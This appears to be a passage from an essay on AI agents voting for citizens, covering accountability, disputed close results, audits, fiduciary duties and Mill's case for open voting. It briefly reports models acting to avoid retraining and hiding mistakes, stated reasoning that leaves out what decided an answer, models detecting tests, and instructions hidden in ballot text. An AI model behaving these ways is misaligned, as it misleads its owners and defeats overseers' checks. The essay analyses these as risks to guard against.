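The comparison with not taking part at all is more persuasive. A fund investor who has never voted on a shareholder proposal has no voting habit to lose and misses no discussion by sending an agent. The deliberative objection and the worry about skill are much weaker for people like this, but they keep their force for a citizen who now reads the proposals and goes to the meetings. Engaged citizens may also be the most likely to sit through a long interview with an agent, so a provider should ask users when they sign up whether they would otherwise take part. A non-voter who starts discussing politics with an agent is also exposed to influence she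 would not otherwise have encountered.

An agent could also make its owner think harder. The Stanford students who had Claude debate them or ask them hard questions probably thought more about the issues than they would have with only a ballot paper. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Luettgau and others, which found that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. Of the three replies, only this one offers engaged citizens something in return for what they might lose. But it also worsens the problem of influence, because an agent that debates with its owner has far more opportunity to change her mind than one that only votes.

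Designers can reduce that conflict by choosing where the arguments come from. The agent could show its owner what other citizens or known organisations have written on both sides, rather than compose its own case. Claude did this for one side when it sent Taylor to the progressive groups' guides. The agent could also leave its owner a few randomly chosen votes each year to decide alone, without seeing how it would have voted. Ten such votes at twenty minutes each would take her a little over three hours. If she was willing to do them, they would keep her in some practice and give the provider fresh answers to check the agent against.

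## Who answers for a vote cast by an agent

A citizen who votes to sell the town's swimming pool can tell a neighbour why she did it. If her agent cast the vote, she may not know the reason, or even that there was a vote.

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or a body such as a court or parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough, because a forum might never examine it. Bovens also excludes consultation before a decision, so on his definition a citizen who gives her agent careful instructions is controlling it but has not yet held anyone to account.

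### Why the agent can't answer alone

An agent can meet most of Bovens's definition of accountability. It can report a vote, give reasons and take questions, and its owner can judge the answers. But it has no office or money to lose, and Bovens includes the possibility of consequences because otherwise the actor only supplies information without risk. His *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. An agent that explains every vote frankly may have the virtue, but the mechanism requires someone who can face consequences.

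Avoiding retraining should not be a voting agent's reason for being careful, even though retraining might look like a consequence for the agent. In some experiments, language models have behaved as if they were trying to avoid retraining, and a voting agent with that motive could hide its mistakes.

The other parties can all face consequences, though they answer for different things.

| Party | What it should answer for | To whom | Possible consequences |
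|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The interview, the choice of model, security, and telling citizens about faults | Citizens, a regulator, the courts | Lost customers, fines, damages, exclusion from the next vote |
| Election authority | Which providers it admits, and whether it counts the right ballots | The courts and parliament | An annulled result, dismissed officials |
| Citizen | Giving the mandate, and what she does about mistakes she knows of | In law, nobody; otherwise, whoever she tells | Criticism |

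A provider that bought its base model from another company should still answer to the citizen for that model, because she had no part in the contract between the two companies. The provider can then make its own claim against the developer.

A single citizen has little power to hold a company with a million customers to account. Schneier and Sanders write in AI Frontiers that people usually pressure institutions collectively, by voting officials out, forcing a ballot measure or picketing the headquarters. An ombudsman could apply the same pressure on behalf of people who use personal agents by collecting their complaints, questioning the provider and publishing the findings. Bovens points out that ombudsmen often can't impose penalties but can still be very effective in getting people redress.

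### A measure that passes by one vote

Suppose agents cast every vote on the sale of the pool, and the sale passes by 5,001 votes to 5,000. A woman then discovers that her agent voted yes, although her profile records that she wants to keep the pool. If it had voted no, the sale would have failed by one vote. At least four things could explain her agent's vote.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence | Who should answer |
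|---|---|---|---|
| Bad profile | She once complained about the council's debts, and the agent recorded that she supports selling loss-making property. It followed that sentence instead of the one about the pool | The profile as the agent read it, linked to the interview | The provider, unless she had approved the sentence |
| Changed model | The provider switched to a base model that interprets the same profile differently | The model versions and instructions, and repeated runs on both versions | The provider |
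| Intrusion | Somebody edited her profile, sent the ballot, or hid an instruction to the agent in the text of the proposal | Log-ins, edits, the key that signed the ballot, and the exact text the agent read | The intruder, and the provider if its security was poor |
| Change of mind | In May she told the agent that she would accept the sale, but the old entry stayed in her profile. In June she regretted it | The dated conversation | The citizen |

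Only the first three are errors, because in the last case the agent followed her latest instruction.

An investigator would have to run each version of the model many times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the old version votes no in 97 of 100 runs and the new one in only 40, the switch is the likely cause. If both vote no in 90, the agent may have given its less common answer. The provider should answer for that too, because it could have taken the majority answer from several runs.

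The provider keeps most of this evidence and is also the obvious suspect, so it must not be able to rewrite the record undetected. At each vote, it could send the election authority a hash, a short code calculated from the whole record. Nobody can read the record from the code, but altering a single character of the record would produce a different code. A hash can't prove that the record was true when it was logged, because an intruder who had already taken over the provider's system could have it log a false conversation.

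A vote buyer could also use a full record as proof of how someone voted, so the provider should encrypt the record and let only an election tribunal decrypt it. The provider should also keep the record long enough to cover a dispute over a close election, which can last much longer than the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for the logs of high-risk systems.

### What a court can do after the count

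One such dispute ended in Canada in 2026. The Liberal candidate Tatiana Auguste had won the Montreal-area seat of Terrebonne by one vote in April 2025. Lee (2026), in *The Supreme Court of Canada Annulled a Federal Election Riding Result*, describes how an election official had put part of his postal code on the return envelopes of about 40 postal voters. He noticed the mistake more than three weeks before election day and destroyed the faulty kits still in the office, but didn't tell his supervisors, and nobody warned the voters. One of them, Emmanuelle Bossé, got her ballot back after the election. She had voted for the runner-up, so counting it would have produced a tie.

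A lower court refused to order a new election because it thought this "human error" had not affected the integrity of the system. According to Castanet's *Supreme Court invalidates result from spring federal election in Terrebonne riding*, Auguste's lawyers argued that treating a clerical error as an irregularity would invite many more challenges. The Supreme Court disagreed in a split decision and annulled the result in February 2026, more than nine months after the vote. Global News reported that this was the first time since 1988 that Canadian courts had overturned an election result. In its written reasons, summarised in Lowrie's (2026) *Supreme Court explains why it invalidated Terrebonne results in 2025 federal election*, the court emphasised that the error was known and correctable. Auguste won the new election in April.

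If a provider found out before the count that an update had changed votes on the pool and kept quiet, it would resemble the official who hid his mistake. A misreading that nobody had noticed would be closer to the error the lower court excused. But the Canadian ruling concerned a mistake by the election authority itself. A court could treat an agent's mistake as a private matter between the citizen and her provider, especially if the authority had counted the ballot exactly as received.

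Bossé could also point to an envelope returned in the post, whereas a citizen with an agent would depend on the provider's record. She had to tell the public how she had voted, which some citizens would be afraid to do. A tribunal that examined such complaints in private would protect them, but everyone else would have to trust its findings.

Correcting only the woman's vote in the pool case would be unfair. If the 10,001 agents were each right 80% of the time, about 2,000 of them voted wrongly, and some of those errors helped the side that lost. Even if the errors were independent and equally likely on both sides, chance would typically move the margin by about 80 votes. If a tribunal corrected only the votes people complained about, the side that found more complainants would win.

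A better rule would be to keep the result provisional when the margin is small, perhaps under 200 votes in this example, and ask every citizen to confirm or replace her agent's vote. This would take everyone's time and delay the result. Campaigners would also know how close the vote was and could press people to switch. The confirmation would still have to happen before the town signs the contract, because a court can declare a parliamentary seat vacant more easily than it can restore a demolished pool. A DAO, whose software may carry out a decision automatically, could build in the same delay.

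### Whether the agent's reasons are the real ones

Fulay and colleagues want agents to explain each vote to shareholders, and they note that the law is unclear about who owes fiduciary duties when an AI votes. They cite the law professor Brandon Garrett, who calls for "glass box" systems that disclose the criteria behind a decision so that people can contest it. A language model that writes down its reasons is still not a glass box, because its explanation can be sensible yet leave out what determined the vote.

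Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, but Betley and colleagues' tie-breaking test suggests newer models have a similar problem.

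A provider can test an agent's stated reason for a vote by changing the fact it relies on. If the stated reason for supporting the sale is that the pool loses money, the provider can rerun the vote with a profitable pool. If the vote changes, the reason probably mattered. If it doesn't, other reasons may have been sufficient, so the test can support an explanation more easily than refute one.

An agent's written reasons can help its owner control later votes, even when they don't describe how the agent decided. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges, whose written reasons help later judges decide new cases. An owner could use her agent's reasons the same way. If the agent's stated reason for a vote is that a pool isn't public land, she can overrule that interpretation, and the provider can store her ruling and check later votes against it.

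### Test ballots, audits and certificates

Before an election, American officials run marked test ballots through their counting machines and compare the totals with the known result. An election authority could test agents similarly by writing profiles that leave no doubt about the right vote, such as one that opposes every sale of public property, and checking how the agents vote on the pool. If a faulty update made 1% of agents get these clear cases wrong, 299 randomly drawn test profiles would have a 95% chance of exposing it. The test would catch serious faults shortly before a vote, but it couldn't measure how well agents handle the vague and contradictory profiles of real people.

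Recent models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. A dishonest provider could also write software to detect tests, as Volkswagen did for diesel emissions tests. The authority should therefore submit its test profiles through ordinary accounts during the real vote and remove their ballots before the count. It would need a reliable list of these ballots, because any it missed would be counted as real votes.

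After an election, some American states compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. When an agent votes, there is no paper ballot marked by the citizen, so an auditor would have to ask citizens how they wanted to vote. People sometimes change their answers, and might do so more often once they knew the result. Even if their answers stayed the same, a sample couldn't settle a one-vote margin.

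Auditors would do better to examine the provider's conduct. They could check that the declared model cast the votes, that the hashes match the records, and that the provider acted on reports of faults. The election authority should choose the auditor and charge the provider for the work, because an auditor who depends on the provider for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

Certification would let the authority exclude a provider that failed these checks. A certificate should cover a particular model version with particular instructions, and lapse when either changes. That would discourage unannounced updates but also delay security fixes, so the authority would need a fast procedure for those. Certification also favours large providers that can afford it. A certified provider will probably present its certificate in court as evidence that it took enough care.

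### A duty of loyalty

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies the law and economics of human agents to AI agents, including the problem of loyalty. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well for systems that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. This doubt supports placing the duty on the provider, which can respond to incentives.

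A duty of loyalty would forbid a provider to take money from a campaign, or to change its agents' instructions so that they favoured a bill the provider was lobbying for. An honest misreading of a voter's preferences would instead breach a duty of care. Jack Balkin has argued for treating companies that hold sensitive data about people as "information fiduciaries", with duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors also owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when the company exploits its users. This conflict would be smaller for a provider that earned its money from subscriptions than for one that sold advertising.

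Fiduciary law could also encourage agents to vote against citizens' opinions. American investment advisers who vote clients' shares must do so in the clients' best interest. If a legislature copied that wording for political agents, a provider could defend voting against a citizen's opinion by saying the vote was good for her, and might even feel obliged to vote that way. The duty should be to carry out her mandate, so that the provider would have to vote in her best interest only if she had asked for a trustee.

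Existing liability rules would help a citizen only a little. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The citizen would still have to prove that she suffered harm for which the law offers a remedy. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted private data, so she might recover the cost of restoring a profile that an intruder corrupted, but she would get no compensation for the vote. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

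English law was once more generous. In *Ashby v White*, in the early eighteenth century, the House of Lords treated the loss of a vote as a harm in itself and let a man claim damages from an official who had refused his vote, even though his candidates had won. A modern statute could set a fixed payment for each lost vote, so that nobody would have to estimate its value. But if it applied to every mistake, a provider whose agents were right 80% of the time would owe about 2,000 payments for the pool vote alone, and few companies would enter the market. It would make more sense to penalise failures that the provider could have prevented, such as an undisclosed change of model, a missing record or a known fault that it didn't report.

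### Whether voters owe one another reasons

The citizen is the only party in the table above with no forum that can demand an explanation, and the secret ballot is designed to ensure this. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), argued that voters should have to answer to the public. He thought a vote was power over other people, which nobody could have a moral right to except as a trust. He concluded that voters should decide like jurors, according to the public good, and normally vote in public. Mill accepted secrecy where powerful people could coerce voters, but believed that in the England of his day voters' own selfishness had become the greater danger.

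Brennan and Pettit's *Unveiling the Vote* (1990) revived the argument with a different account of motives. One ballot rarely changes the result of a large election, so people can vote from whim or prejudice without consequences for themselves. If friends might find out how they voted, they would want to vote in a way they could defend, which in a varied society usually means appealing to the common good. Brennan and Pettit propose only a modest change, in which several voters enter the polling station together and go to different booths for different candidates. Nobody could choose secrecy, because that would let people avoid defending their votes. Brennan and Pettit think bribery would be a minor threat in large electorates, but they do not firmly recommend open voting.

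Voting through an agent weakens the public accountability that arguments for open voting rely on. Mill believed that merely having to account for their conduct pushes people towards conduct they can decently defend. But a language model can write a decent defence of either a yes or a no vote within seconds, so its owner could publish excellent reasons for a vote without having considered any of them. She could also blame the agent. *Against the secret ballot*, another argument for a form of open voting, gives shame a central role, and a voter who can truthfully say "my agent did that" has less to be ashamed of.

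Lever (2007), in *Mill and the Secret Ballot*, rejects the idea that voters are trustees. A trustee usually acts for someone who can't act for himself, but other voters can act for themselves. Legislators make binding decisions for others, while a citizen can only help to accept or reject a candidate, so she doesn't owe the public the same openness. Lever concludes that voting is a right that duties to other people may limit. A voter can do wrong by selling her vote or using it recklessly, even if she doesn't owe everyone an explanation.

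Lever's objection about power is less convincing when citizens vote directly on laws. If Lavi's proposal were in force and agents decided every bill, their owners would together act as a legislature, and Mill's comparison between voters and members of parliament would be harder to dismiss. But each owner would still have only one vote among millions and would need protection from her employer. A platform could publish agents' reasons without names, so the losing side could examine the arguments, but no particular voter would have to answer for them.

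### The citizen who never checks

Suppose the woman in the pool case had never opened her agent's reports. The swimmers who lost their pool could still reasonably hold her responsible, because she chose to let software exercise power over them and could have read the reports or abstained. If ignorance excused her, people could escape responsibility for their votes by delegating them and ignoring the results. Mill would judge her especially harshly, because he compared a vote to a juror's verdict, and a juror who sent a machine to deliver his verdict would have failed in his duty even if the verdict was correct.

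The owner can answer that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. She didn't choose the base model, and a report that gave a plausible reason might not have revealed the mistake. Checking 200 votes a year would take hours, and very few Habermolt users ever revised an opinion, so a provider can expect most customers to miss errors. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they had little control over. If the law blamed the owner, the provider would have less reason to improve the agent.

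A citizen's defence is strong if a bad vote resulted from a hidden change of model or an intrusion, unless the provider had warned her. It is weaker if the vote resulted from an inaccurate profile of her views, because reading a page about them once a year is a small effort compared with the power she has handed over. If she knew that the agent often misread her views and kept it running, she shares responsibility for the votes that followed, even those she never saw.

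Failing to check an agent's votes doesn't justify a legal penalty. Someone who marks a ballot at random faces none, and the owner of an unchecked agent has at least stated her views. But a careless voter does this once every few years, while an unchecked agent can repeat the same mistake 200 times a year. A provider could limit this by asking owners to review a few recent votes, perhaps every six months, and suspending the agent's power to vote until they do. Some owners would never do the review, and their agents would stop voting.
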